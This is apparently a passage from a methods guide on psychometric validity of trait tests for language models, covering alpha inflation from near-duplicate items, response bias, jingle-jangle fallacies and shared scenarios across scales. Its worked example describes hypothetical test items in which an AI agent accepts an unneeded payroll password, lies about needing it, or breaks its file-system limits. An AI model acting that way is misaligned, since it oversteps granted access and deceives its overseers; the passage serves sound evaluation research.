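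If a scale covers only two situations, the trait's share can never exceed 0.40, however many near-duplicates the scale has. Near-duplicates can also make a good scale worse. Adding five near-duplicates of one item to the ten distinct items raises alpha from 0.71 to 0.86 but lowers the trait's share from 0.71 to 0.60.

Milder repetition inflates alpha less. A scale of five near-duplicate pairs has an alpha of 0.78 and a trait share of 0.59. Near-duplicates may also share only part of their specific variance. If the items within each of the two groups of five share half of it, alpha is 0.83 and the trait share is 0.50.

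### An old warning

Psychologists described this problem decades before language models wrote test items. In 1954 Jane Loevinger described the attenuation paradox, in which making a scale more consistent beyond a certain point does not make it more valid and may make it less so. This is a paradox because measurement error weakens (attenuates) a scale's correlations with everything else, so a more consistent scale should predict behaviour better. Raymond Cattell used the term "bloated specific" for a factor that is really the specific variance of one item, enlarged by repetition. If a test contains enough rewordings of one question, a factor analysis will group them together, and a researcher may mistake the resulting factor for a trait.

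In 1995, Lee Anna Clark and David Watson gave the example of three statements about feeling uncomfortable at parties, uneasy at large social gatherings and anxious at big social events. Nearly everyone will accept all three or reject all three, so together they are hardly more informative than any one alone. Clark and Watson also imagined two researchers who each want to measure negative emotion in general. One asks about feeling scared, angry, guilty, sad and scornful. The other asks about feeling scared, fearful, anxious, worried and nervous. The second list will have the higher alpha, but it measures fear rather than negative emotion in general.

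In *Does item homogeneity indicate internal consistency or item redundancy in psychometric scales?*, Boyle (1991) objected to the term "internal consistency" because a high value may only mean that a scale contains one item rephrased several times. He recommended items that relate strongly to the trait but weakly to one another. Test writers can follow this advice only partly, because two items that each correlate at 0.7 with a trait will correlate at about 0.49 with each other even if they have nothing else in common.

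A scale can also have a moderate average correlation and a high alpha while measuring two separate things. Cortina (1993) constructed an example with 18 items in two sets of nine. Items correlated at 0.50 within a set and at zero between sets, which gave an average correlation of about 0.24 and an alpha of 0.85. Clark and Watson therefore advised checking the individual correlations as well as their average, and wanted nearly all of them to lie between 0.15 and 0.50.

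Some scales for people still break this guideline by a wide margin. In *Development and Psychometric Evaluation of the Peritoneal Dialysis Treatment Adherence Scale*, the average correlation between items within each of the questionnaire's eight parts ranged from about 0.78 to 0.92, and one pair of items reached 0.97. The researchers therefore interpreted the high alphas cautiously. The attitude scale in *Testing and Validating Green Dental Laboratory ‘Knowledge, Attitude, and Practice’ (KAP) Scale* had an alpha of 0.984, and its developers suggested testing a shorter version. *Extending the Technology Acceptance Model*, a survey of nursing and midwifery students in Ghana, reports alphas of up to 0.957 and attributes part of the high reliability to items that closely paraphrase one another.

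Alkhadim (2022), in *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, tried to calculate the inflation for a three-item scale on wanting to outperform other students, answered by 37 people. Alkhadim used a text-similarity score to remove the overlap in meaning from each correlation, then recalculated alpha. The original alpha was 0.899. The corrected alpha is 0.66 in the abstract and 0.793 in the results, but the paper's corrected correlations give 0.75. The method also treats similarity between texts as if it were a correlation between answers, and it removes too much, since items about one trait should share some meaning. A correction based on the answers themselves, such as those at the end of this section, is easier to defend.

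### When a high alpha is justified

Some researchers dispute that repetition makes alpha too high. In *Part II*, the sequel to a widely cited critique of how researchers use alpha, Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) defend it as a cautious estimate of repeatability. In classical test theory, reliability is the correlation between two administrations of equivalent tests under the same conditions. The "true score" therefore includes everything that would recur, even effects of wording and situation that nobody meant to measure.

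By this definition, alpha underestimates reliability for both scales in the example. All the variance except the error would recur, so reliability is 26 / 28, or 0.93, for the ten distinct items and 50 / 52, or 0.96, for the two groups. The alphas are lower, at 0.71 and 0.90, as the theory requires. Critics treat the shared wording as correlated error and conclude that alpha can exceed reliability. Sijtsma and Pfadt reply that an influence that recurs is not error in this theory, whose proof that alpha cannot exceed reliability assumes uncorrelated errors. To separate the intended trait from other influences, a researcher should fit a factor model and calculate a different coefficient, omega.

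The mathematics on both sides is sound, and the dispute is mainly about which quantity should be called "reliability". For tests of language models, repeatability is easy to measure without alpha, because a researcher can run the test again in a fresh conversation and the model won't remember the questions as a person would. Contreras did this and found correlations of at least 0.965 between runs. People usually report alpha as evidence that the items measure a common trait, and repeated items do make it misleading for that purpose. Sijtsma and Pfadt themselves say that alpha should not be used to measure internal consistency, because scales with very different structures can have the same value.

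A high alpha may be easier to defend if the trait itself is narrow, such as readiness to confirm false statements about capital cities. The trait then includes what would be specific variance under a broad definition of sycophancy. Ten items that correlate at 0.80 have an alpha of 0.98. The trait accounts for only 0.24 of the variance in their total under the broad definition, but 0.98 under a definition that includes everything the items share. Clark and Watson also allowed for the breadth of the trait, suggesting average correlations of 0.15 to 0.20 for a broad trait such as extraversion and 0.40 to 0.50 for a narrow one such as talkativeness.

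Defining a trait narrowly can justify similar items only if the conclusions are equally narrow. A scale that tests sycophancy only with questions about capital cities can't show that one model is more sycophantic than another in general. Even for a narrow trait, changing "insists" to "is adamant" rarely tests anything new, so paraphrased items can still inflate alpha.

Clark and Watson's ranges need some adjustment for language models. The alphas and lengths of Contreras's five scales imply average correlations between items of about 0.45 to 0.59. The broadest scale, responsiveness, averages about 0.54, far above the range for a broad trait. But each item score is an average over 30 runs, which removes most of the random error and raises the correlations. In the worked example, this would raise the correlation between two distinct items only from 0.20 to about 0.25, so averaging probably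 explains only part of the difference.

### Choosing items for consistency makes it worse

Test builders often write more items than they need and keep those that correlate best with the rest of the pool. When the pool contains a group of near-duplicates, this rule selects them.

In a hypothetical pool of 40 items with the same variances as before, ten items are near-duplicates of one question and 30 are about different situations. All 40 measure the trait equally well, each correlating with it at 0.45. But a near-duplicate correlates at 0.68 with the sum of the other 39 items, and a distinct item at 0.40, because the pool contains nine more versions of the near-duplicate and none of the distinct item. A researcher who keeps the ten items with the highest such correlations will keep the ten near-duplicates. Alpha then rises from 0.92 to 0.98, while the trait's share of the score falls from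 0.79 to 0.24. With ten of the distinct items instead, the trait's share would have been 0.71.

Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, showed the same effect with real data: answers from 520 quiz app users to 241 questions about health knowledge. From these questions, an algorithm that tries many combinations and gradually favours the successful ones chose three 75-item tests, one for consistency, one for coverage and one for a balance of the two.

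| Test chosen for | Average correlation within topics | Consistency of the health-behaviour questions (omega) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Balance | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Coverage | 0.05 | 0.36 |

In the most consistent test, 12 of the 15 questions on healthy behaviour were about nutrition, and "vitamin C" was the right answer to several of them. The test had no questions on hygiene or the effects of drugs. It shared far fewer questions with the test chosen for coverage than the 23 or so expected by chance.

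The balanced test is encouraging because it kept most of the consistency. However, it still leaned towards nutrition, and one of its five topics, illness, missed its target by a wide margin. Steger and colleagues had no data on the users' health, so they couldn't check which test predicted it best. They used low correlations as a proxy for broad coverage, which is risky because bad items also correlate weakly. Someone with a content grid can instead require a minimum number of items per cell and use correlations only to choose items within a cell.

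Selection of this kind also affects tests written for language models. Contreras kept 100 of the 240 statements, mainly those strongly connected to one factor and weakly connected to the others. The alphas of the final scales are therefore partly a result of the selection. Recalculating them on a second set of runs gave nearly the same values, from 0.931 to 0.972, which shows that random variation between runs was not responsible. But those runs came from the same 25 models, so they can't show what alpha would be for other models.

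Lim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators*, observe that most work on generated questionnaires checks reliability and neglects validity. To select items, they have a language model play 500 respondents who have the trait but differ in circumstances that could change their answers, such as an extravert who already has plenty of friends and skips social events. They keep the items whose answers correlate best with an established questionnaire. Their choices ranked in the top 1% of possible selections for the Big Five, and in the top 13% for two other sets of traits, when judged against human answers. The method doesn't protect against repetition, though, because ten close paraphrases of one question in the established questionnaire should all score very well.

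### Response bias

A model's answers may be consistent because of response bias as well as repeated items. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff) measured this bias by comparing 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item personality questionnaire.

The test depends on reverse-keyed items, which make it possible to separate a trait from rating bias. Suppose a model rates statements from 1 to 5, its true level of extraversion is 4, and it has a bias of 0.5 toward high ratings. On ordinary items, its average is 4.5. On reverse-keyed items, its extraversion corresponds to a rating of 2, which the bias raises to 2.5. Half the difference between the two averages is 1, so the trait is one point above the scale's midpoint of 3. Half their sum is 3.5, which is above the midpoint by 0.5, the size of the bias.

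Across many respondents, the two averages move in opposite directions if people or models differ mainly in the trait, and in the same direction if they differ mainly in bias. Under the study's assumptions, the correlation ρ between the averages gives bias's share of the variation:

share due to bias = (1 + ρ) / 2

For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variation among people and 84% among models. Across all five traits, the ranges were 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models. Five models gave the same rating to every item, but ρ remained positive for every trait when they were excluded. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight models but more biased than people overall.

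The researchers then compared 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks with different proportions of reverse-keyed items. In those with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. In those with balanced keying, the average correlation was close to zero. The average correlation fell as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose, and this relationship was much stronger among models (r = −0.95) than among people (r = −0.41).

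A low alpha on a balanced scale doesn't prove that the trait is absent, however. Suppose the trait accounts for 0.2 of each item's variance, response bias for 0.4, and influences unique to that item for the other 0.4. With ten items keyed the same way, every pair correlates at 0.6 and alpha is 0.94, but the trait accounts for only 0.31 of the variance in total scores. With five items keyed each way, the bias cancels out when the researcher reverses the scores on one set and adds up all ten. The trait's share rises to 0.83, which makes the balanced scale the better measure, but alpha falls to 0.65 because the bias makes oppositely keyed items correlate negatively after the reversal.

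Response bias and repetition need different remedies. Removing near-duplicates does not remove response bias, which affects every item regardless of content. Adding reverse-keyed items does not remove repetition if they only negate existing statements. Repetition raises correlations within groups of similar items, while response bias raises them between all items keyed the same way, including those with nothing else in common.

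Scenarios can have the same problem even though they don't use a rating scale. In two-option questions, a model may prefer the option labelled B, so the option that indicates the trait should come first in half of the items. In open-ended conversations that test for sycophancy, some scenarios could have a user who insists on something surprising but true. Otherwise, a model that contradicts everybody would get a perfect score.

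### Items that give away the trait

A model may also answer consistently because it recognizes what the items measure. "Has a forgiving nature" obviously measures agreeableness, and a model trained to seem pleasant can give the pleasant answer each time. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested this with eight open-weight models and two questionnaires, one on the Big Five and one on ten human values. They rewrote all 84 items to make what they measured less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

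They measured consistency differently from alpha, as the share of variation among each model's item scores that depended on which trait an item belonged to. On the personality questionnaire, this share fell from 0.492 to 0.241 after the rewriting, with a drop in all eight models. On the values questionnaire, it fell only from 0.526 to 0.432, a change that chance could explain (p = 0.078). The rewriting had also disguised the values items less well, since the models' accuracy at recognising the value being measured fell only from 0.70 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect.

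The personality result is strong evidence that wording affects consistency, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of obvious cues from the effect of repetition, because replacing trait words with specific behaviours also makes the items less alike. For example, two items that both say "talkative" in some form may become one about long conversations and one about speaking first in a group, and a model could reasonably answer those differently.

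Comparing models before and after instruction tuning separates the two somewhat better. On the original values questionnaire, tuning increased the share from 0.417 to 0.613 on average, with a rise in all four pairs of models. On the rewritten items, the share stayed at about 0.45. The items were the same before and after tuning, so their similarity alone can't explain the increase. Tuning seems to make models respond more strongly to a value they can recognise. With only four pairs, this result is only suggestive, and the personality questionnaire showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

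Song and colleagues also examined how likely each model was to produce particular replies to users' everyday questions. Human ratings had already linked these replies to the same traits and values. Replies linked to the same trait or value were no more alike in probability than replies grouped at random. The models could rarely identify which trait a reply represented.

### Consistent scales that did not predict behaviour

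A scale can have a high alpha even when its scores say little about how a model behaves. In Contreras's study of 25 models, all five scales had an alpha of at least 0.93. To compare the models' self-descriptions with their behavior, Contreras gave each model 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the 2,500 answers for the same five traits. The correlation between a model's questionnaire score and its human ratings averaged 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

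Noise in people's ratings can't explain why they correlated so weakly with the models' own scores. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. They also agreed reasonably well with ratings from a panel of language models, with an average correlation of 0.51. The clearest case is guardedness, the trait people agreed on most, where the models' own scores correlated with people's ratings at −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70.

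The study shows that a scale can be consistent without being valid, but it doesn't show that near-duplicates caused the consistency. The final scales contain some similar statements, but response bias could also have contributed if selection upset the balance of reverse-keyed items. Training may also have taught the models a coherent way of describing themselves that has little to do with how they act, which is the explanation Contreras prefers. In that case, even a scale with no repeated ideas would have a high alpha and fail to predict behaviour. Measuring the effect of repetition would require comparing versions of a scale with and without near-duplicates, using the same models and the same behaviour.

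Whether a scale appears valid also depends on the choice of raters. The models' scores on responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings from the panel of language models but at only 0.18 with ratings from people, so a developer who validated the scale with the panel alone would have thought it worked.

### Four checks on a scale

All four checks below start with groups of similar items. The researcher should form these groups by comparing the items' texts before looking at the answers, because grouping items by how strongly their answers correlate would guarantee a high correlation within groups. The table applies the checks to the two scales from the beginning of this section.

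| Check | Ten distinct items | Two groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alpha, for comparison | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Alpha with one item kept per group | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Average correlation within groups | no groups | 0.80 |
| Average correlation between groups | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Hierarchical omega | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Agreement between halves on different situations | 0.71 | 0.38 |

The simplest check is to recompute alpha with one item kept per group, but alpha also falls because the scale is shorter. Putting the original average correlation and the new number of items into the formula for alpha gives the value expected from shortening alone. Two items that correlate at 0.467 would have an alpha of 0.64, so the fall from 0.90 to 0.64 is due to length and the further fall to 0.33 is due to repetition. If the new alpha is close to the value predicted from length alone, repetition had inflated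 the original alpha very little.

Choosing which item to keep is somewhat arbitrary, so it is often better to average each group's items into one score and calculate alpha from those scores. In the example this gives 0.38, which equals the trait's share of the variance. A low value from only two or three groups means that the scale has too few situations to measure the trait, not that the trait is unreal.

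The average correlation between groups is the best evidence that items about different situations measure something in common. If it is near zero, the scale doesn't measure a common trait, whatever its alpha. The gap between the average correlation within groups and the average between groups shows how much the near-duplicates add. If there is no gap, models don't answer the supposed near-duplicates more alike than other items, and the researcher may be able to keep them. If both averages are high, the trait may be strong, or a response bias may run through the whole scale. Averaging same-keyed and opposite-keyed pairs separately helps to distinguish these two explanations.

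Hierarchical omega comes from a factor model in which one general factor affects all the items and each group of items also has its own factor. Omega is the square of the summed loadings on the general factor, divided by the variance of the total score. In the example, each of the ten loadings is the square root of 0.2, or 0.447. Their sum is 4.47, which squares to 20, so omega is 20 / 52, or 0.38. A version of omega that also counts the group factors gives 50 / 52, or 0.96. A large gap between the two values means the score is repeatable but depends heavily on particular situations.

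The factor model used to estimate hierarchical omega needs at least three groups of items, unless the researcher adds an assumption such as equal loadings. It also needs many respondents. Textbooks advise 200 to 300 for factor analysis, and few studies have that many language models. With 25 language models and 40 items, an alpha based on group averages is likely to be more trustworthy. A high hierarchical omega also doesn't show what the general factor is, and that factor could be a response bias.

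For the last check, the researcher divides the scale so that no situation appears in both halves, correlates the two half-scores, and adjusts for the halves being shorter than the full scale. The adjustment, which Cortina describes, is

2r / (1 + r)

where r is the correlation between the halves. With one group in each half, r is 0.24 and the adjusted value is 0.38. The usual method of putting odd-numbered items in one half and even-numbered items in the other can hide the problem completely. If it puts three near-duplicates from one group and two from the other in each half, the adjusted value is 0.94, because each half contains copies of what is in the other.

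In the strongest version of this check, different people or different generators write the two halves from the same definition, with balanced keying in each. If the halves agree closely, the score doesn't depend on one writer's favourite scenes. Low agreement is harder to interpret, because the trait may vary between situations or one half may be badly written. The check is also imprecise when few models are tested. With 25 independent models, a correlation of 0.24 has a 95% interval from about −0.17 to 0.58, which includes both zero and the 0.56 expected from ten distinct items.

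## When scales for different traits ask about the same thing

A situation that recurs within one scale inflates that scale's alpha. If it also recurs in scales for other traits, it makes those traits look related. A researcher may then report that power-seeking models also tend to lie, when both scores depend largely on how models respond to the same kind of offer.

### One offer, three traits

Researchers usually have a generator write items for one trait at a time, without showing it the other scales. A generator that tends to reuse a particular scene can therefore use it for every trait, and keeping a separate running list for each trait won't prevent this.

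Suppose the most common scene is an offer of extra access. An AI agent is sorting a company's files when an administrator offers it the payroll system password, which it doesn't need for the task. Small changes turn this scene into items for three scales.

| Scale | What the item adds to the scene | Answer that raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | Nothing | The agent accepts the password |
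| Dishonesty | The administrator asks whether the task requires payroll access | The agent falsely says that it does |
| Disobedience | The agent's instructions limit it to the file system | The agent accepts the password anyway |

The scoring rules differ, and each item looks reasonable on its own. But a model that turns down any access it doesn't need has no reason to lie about needing it, and it won't break the rule about the file system either. It gets a low score on all three items, even if it would readily lie to a customer about a refund. A model that accepts whatever help it is offered may get three high scores. Each scale's score therefore depends on how the model reacts to the offer, as well as on whatever its item measures of the intended trait.

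Two clinician prompts in the 53-trait audit, both about a user who can't concentrate, overlap in the same way. In a battery of that size, with 40 items per trait, about 98% of item pairs span two scales, and a filter that works through one scale at a time never checks those pairs.

### How uncorrelated traits come to correlate

Suppose power-seeking and dishonesty are uncorrelated across the tested models. Each scale has ten items with the same variances as before: 0.2 from the trait, 0.6 from specific variance and 0.2 from error. Five items in each scale use the offer of access, and these ten items across the two scales share all of their specific variance. Each remaining item has its own situation.

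The variance of each scale's total has four parts:

- The trait contributes 10² × 0.2 = 20.
- The offer of access contributes 5² × 0.6 = 15.
- The five other situations contribute 5 × 0.6 = 3.
- Error contributes 10 × 0.2 = 2.

The total is 40. The two scales have only the offer in common. Pairing the five access items in one scale with the five in the other gives 25 pairs, each with a covariance of 0.6, so the covariance between the totals is 15. The correlation is

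15 / √(40 × 40) = 0.375

although the traits themselves correlate at zero.

Neither scale's alpha gives any warning. Within a scale, the ten pairs of access items correlate at 0.80 and the other 35 pairs at 0.20. The average is 0.333, and alpha is 3.33 / 4, or 0.83. For a correlation between two scales, the usual correction for unreliability divides by the square root of the product of their alphas:

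0.375 / √(0.83 × 0.83) = 0.45

The correction assumes that random error has weakened a real correlation. Here there is no real correlation, so the correction only enlarges a false one.

The size of the error depends on how the overlap is distributed. The table gives the false correlation between two ten-item scales for four kinds of overlap.

| Overlap between the scales | Correlation | After correction |
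|---|---|---|
| One situation, used once in each scale | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Five situations, each used once in each scale | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| One situation, used five times in each scale | 0.375 | 0.45 |
| One situation, used for every item in both scales | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Two scales that share five situations, each used once per scale, have much less false correlation than two scales that each use the same situation five times. Each repeat in one scale covaries with every repeat in the other, so the covariance between the scales grows with the square of the number of repeats. Replacing near-duplicates within each scale therefore also removes most of the false correlation between scales, even if each keeps one item about the offer.

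If the two scales score the situation in opposite directions, the false correlation is negative. Suppose the second scale measures caution, and accepting the password lowers its score. The covariance becomes −15 and the correlation −0.375, or −0.45 after correction. Opposite scoring can also hide a real relation. If the two traits truly correlated at 0.75, they would add 0.75 × 20 = 15 to the covariance, the shared situation would subtract 15, and the scales would appear unrelated.

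Mixing the scoring directions within a scale reduces the problem. If accepting the password raised the score on three of the second scale's five access items and lowered it on the other two, most of the effect would cancel out, and the false correlation between uncorrelated traits would fall to 0.09. But items of the second kind may be hard to write, because refusing an unnecessary password is rarely a sign of power-seeking or dishonesty.

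Repetition can also make one trait look like two. Suppose two scales with different names measure the same trait, but five items in one are about access and five in the other are about refunds. The totals again have a variance of 40, and the shared trait gives them a covariance of 20. They correlate at 0.50, or 0.60 after correction, so a researcher would probably conclude that the traits are related but distinct. *What are we really measuring* describes a similar problem in questionnaires for people, where two sets of items may form separate factors only because they use different vocabularies.

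### One trait under two names

Psychologists use the term "jangle fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that two scales measure different things because they have different names. Truman Kelley described it in 1927. The reverse mistake, called the jingle fallacy, is assuming that two scales measure the same thing because they share a name. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) illustrates the jangle fallacy with grit and conscientiousness, which may be two names for the same set of items, such as "I finish whatever I begin".

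In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, the same researchers (Wulff and Mata, 2025) developed an automatic search for such cases and applied it to a public collection of 4,452 personality items in 459 scales. They fine-tuned an embedding model on 200,000 pairs of items to predict how strongly people's answers to the two items correlate. They averaged the embeddings of each scale's items to represent its content, and embedded its name separately. Two scales with very similar content but dissimilar names may be a case of the jangle fallacy.

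Wulff and Mata derived the method's two cutoffs from assumptions about how many different traits the collection measures. If there were 100 equally common traits, about 1% of pairs of scales would measure the same trait, so they treated the most similar 1% of pairs as the same. If there were only five, 80% of pairs would measure different traits, so they treated the least similar 80% as different. In this collection, a pair counted as a jangle candidate if the cosine similarity was at least 0.64 between the scales' contents and below 0.25 between their names.

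The search found 164 candidates for the jangle fallacy and 340 for the jingle fallacy. Many of the jangle candidates shared items, on average 3.8 out of a possible 9.7. For example, a conscientiousness scale and an organization scale shared seven items, including "follow a schedule". Shared items don't fully explain the jangle candidates, since seven candidates had none and 3,785 pairs of scales shared one to three items without becoming candidates. A "happiness" scale and a "forcefulness" scale shared few items, but the items in both were largely about self-confidence and self-doubt.

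These are candidates for a person to check, and their number depends on cutoffs that the researchers describe as arbitrary. The model also learned the size of correlations but not their direction, so it may treat honesty and dishonesty as the same content. Its scale-level predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.92 for items in its training data and at 0.63 for new items. Someone using this method on a trait battery should also compare individual items, because averaging the embeddings of a scale's items can hide a situation that only some of them share.

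Merging scales is one possible remedy, but it can put different traits under one name. When Wulff and Mata regrouped the scales under 68 names, the number of jangle candidates fell from 164 to 13, but 215 jingle candidates remained. They also warn in a later article that similar meaning doesn't prove that two constructs are identical. Feelings of stress and stress hormone levels, for example, are closely related in language but may need separate measures. *Beyond redundancy* argues more broadly that researchers who look mainly for redundancy can mistake real conceptual differences for duplication. In a trait battery, accepting a password and lying about needing it are different behaviours, even if the scenes are similar.

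Comparing meanings can also miss overlap. In *Using multi-rater and test-retest data to detect overlap*, Henry, Wood and colleagues had people rate how similar in meaning 400 pairs of personality items were, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (essentially the same). They compared these ratings with correlations between the items, corrected for random error and for the habits of individual raters. To make these corrections, they correlated people's ratings of themselves on one item with an acquaintance's ratings of them on the other, then divided the result by how well the two raters agreed when both rated the same item.

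"Am able to control my cravings" and "Easily resist temptations" were rated 0.77 for similarity in meaning but had a corrected correlation of 0.97. The similarity rating was higher than the corrected correlation for only 23 of the 400 pairs. The two measures still ranked the pairs in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.82. So similarity ratings are useful for deciding which pairs to examine first, but a low rating doesn't show that two items or scales measure different things.

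Part of the gap probably reflects real relations between traits. People who fear the worst also tend to get stressed easily, even though the two statements mean different things. So it makes sense to look at answers as well as the wording of the items before deciding whether two scales are distinct.

### Two tests of whether models keep traits apart

Psychologists often check whether two scales are distinct with the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT. It divides the average correlation between items from different scales by the average correlation between items from the same scale:

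HTMT = r_between / √(r_within 1 × r_within 2)

A ratio of 1 means that items from different scales correlate as strongly as items from the same scale. A common rule requires a value below 0.85. In the example with the offer of access, 25 of the 100 pairs between the scales correlate at 0.60 and the rest at zero, so the average is 0.15. The ratio is 0.15 / 0.333, or 0.45. This equals the corrected correlation because the two calculations are the same when the alphas are standardised.

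Uncorrelated traits would pass the 0.85 rule even with this much overlap, though they would falsely appear related. But the overlap can push moderately related traits over the limit. With five shared items in each scale, two traits that truly correlate at 0.67 would have a ratio of 0.85.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, calculated the ratio for 37 language models acting as survey respondents. Each model answered 68 items in the role of each of 100 real Lithuanian employees, using profiles that gave details such as age, education and job but not the employees' own answers. The items came from four questionnaires, which covered attitudes to change, engagement with change, engagement at work and job performance. Each questionnaire has three subscales, so comparing subscales within each questionnaire gave 12 pairs.

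On average, the ratio exceeded 0.85 for 67% of a model's subscale pairs where it was defined, compared with 33% for the employees. (The ratio can be undefined if, for instance, a model gives the same answer to an item in every role.) Two models had ratios above 0.85 on 11 of 12 pairs, while only Qwen3.5 397B had four, the same number as the employees.

The researchers suggest that overlapping wording is partly responsible, and they offer two hypotheses about how. If a profile suggests a hardworking employee, the model may give favourable answers to every item that sounds like hard work, whether it measures task performance or helping the wider organisation. The model may also reuse its rating of one item for later items that share words with it. The employees answered the same items, so overlapping wording can explain the difference only if models respond to it more strongly than people do.

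The result is only indirect evidence about generated trait batteries. People wrote these questionnaires for other people, and subscales of one questionnaire, such as vigour and dedication at work, should overlap somewhat. The models also received all 68 items in a single call, so they could make later answers consistent with earlier ones. The 100 respondents were roles played by one model, not different models. Still, the study shows that a model can blur distinctions that people make on the same items, so better items alone may not separate the traits.

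A second test separates the effect of a trait from the effect of how researchers measure it. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, had four models play 75 well-known people and fictional characters. They measured six characteristics, such as assertiveness and productiveness, using a self-rating questionnaire, fixed-choice scenarios, and open questions that another model scored. They also varied how they described each persona to the model, which produced 360 tests in total.

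The tests use three criteria that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. Take assertiveness, measured by both self-ratings and scenarios:

- The two assertiveness scores should correlate significantly above zero. This held in 99% of tests.
- They should correlate more strongly with each other than assertiveness on one method does with a different characteristic on the other. This held in 79%.
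- They should also correlate more strongly than assertiveness and a different characteristic measured by the same method. This held in 71%.

All three criteria held in 68% of tests, and in 75% and 63% of tests on two further sets of personas, which the researchers drew from ordinary users' conversations with chatbots. The last criterion is the hardest to meet because anything that affects all answers collected with one method, such as a tendency to choose high ratings, can make different traits correlate.

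The failures were concentrated in a few characteristics. Respectfulness and emotional volatility met all three criteria in every test, while creative imagination met the second in 33% of its tests and the third in 18%. The questionnaire behind the study treats creative imagination and intellectual curiosity as two parts of open-mindedness, so some overlap between them may be legitimate. The criteria can't distinguish such overlap from overlap caused by the method. They also can't rule out a bias that one model introduces into all three methods, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

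Neither study used fine-tuned variants of a model, and there seems to be no direct test of the problem on them. A direct test would give the same variants two versions of a battery, one with situations shared across traits and one without, and compare the correlations between traits. Hunter and colleagues removed questions that moved several traits at once. This addresses the same concern but doesn't by itself show how much false correlation those questions caused.

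Testing fine-tuned variants of a model carries an extra risk, because the fine-tuning data may contain the same scene as the test. Suppose a developer trains a model to seek power with examples in which an agent accepts extra access, and five of the ten items on a dishonesty scale also ask about accepting extra access. If the training raises the model's scores on those five items by 40 points and doesn't change the others, its average dishonesty score rises by 20 points. Power-seeking then appears to have spread to dishonesty, even if the model is no more likely to lie in other situations.

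### Finding the overlap before and after testing

The easiest check is to compare the text of items across the whole battery. Average similarity within and between traits is a reasonable start, but it can hide overlap concentrated in some of the items. In the example with the offer of access, suppose the 25 pairs of access items from different scales have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and the other 75 pairs 0.3. The average between the scales is then 0.43. If the ten access pairs within a scale have a similarity of 0.85 and the other pairs 0.35, the average within the scale is 0.46. The scales narrowly pass because the average is higher within a scale than between them, although half the items in each have a close match in the other.

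Finding each item's nearest neighbour in any other scale and reading the closest pairs is therefore more useful. The program should embed the situation without the scoring instructions, which name the trait and make the items look more different than they are. Hommel and Arslan's model, which predicts correlations between scales from their text, could be another baseline. A high predicted correlation is a reason to read the items, but it also reflects real relations between human traits, because the model was trained on people's answers.

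Another check is to shuffle all the items, remove their trait labels and scoring instructions, and have judges sort them by trait. Judges should be able to choose several traits or none. If they assign an item about access to power-seeking, dishonesty and disobedience, the scene gives too little reason to score it for only one. Counting how often judges confuse particular traits also shows which scales need new items or clearer definitions.

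Some confusion between traits is normal even with established questionnaires. In *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment*, Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco (2025) had ten graduate psychology students match items to the Big Five traits. They also tested five embedding models, which assigned each item to the trait whose other items were most similar to it on average.

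| Items | Students | Embedding models |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of behaviour | 82% correct | 64% to 80% |
| Short descriptions of character | 72% correct | 75% to 97.5% |

The 82% figure comes from the paper's text, while its summary table gives 84%. The students correctly matched only half of the behavioural items about extraversion. Of the embedding models, the one Wulff and Mata had fine-tuned on personality items did best on the short descriptions, but it reached only 72% on the descriptions of behaviour. Scenarios for language models resemble descriptions of behaviour more than short statements such as "is talkative", so people are probably better judges of them than embedding models are.

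Another weakness of the embedding method is that it may sort items by scene instead of by trait, because it compares each item with the others in the battery. If every power-seeking item were about passwords and every dishonesty item about refunds, it could sort them perfectly without using anything that distinguishes the two traits, and its accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. Human judges who see only the definitions and one item at a time are less likely to make this mistake.

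Once models have answered, the researcher can recompute the correlation without the overlapping items. In the example, removing the five access items from both scales leaves five distinct items in each, and the false correlation disappears. If the traits truly correlated at 0.50, the full scales would correlate at 0.63, or 0.75 after correction. Without the access items, the scales would be shorter and less reliable, so they would correlate at 0.28, which the correction would raise to the true 0.50.

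Removing the access items from only one scale would also eliminate the shared situation, but the correction would then give 0.39. This correction would be too small because the other scale's alpha would still include the access items' common variance. Removing the overlap from both scales is safest when calculating a correlation. Each scale can still keep its access items for its own score if they belong to the trait.

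Using a different judge model for each trait can remove another source of false correlation. If one judge scores every trait, it may give an unpleasant answer a high score for both dishonesty and disobedience, whatever the scoring instructions. Correcting by alpha doesn't remove this bias because the judge applies it consistently, as Henry and colleagues point out for human raters. But separate judges won't remove the effect of a shared situation, because that effect is already in the tested model's answers.

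### Writing every trait into every situation

The most informative design uses the same situations for every trait. The researcher chooses, say, ten situations and writes one item per trait for each. One situation might be the offer of access, another a customer's request for a refund, and a third a colleague's mistake in a report. Each situation has to be able to reveal every trait, which may rule out some good situations and limit how many traits the battery can include.

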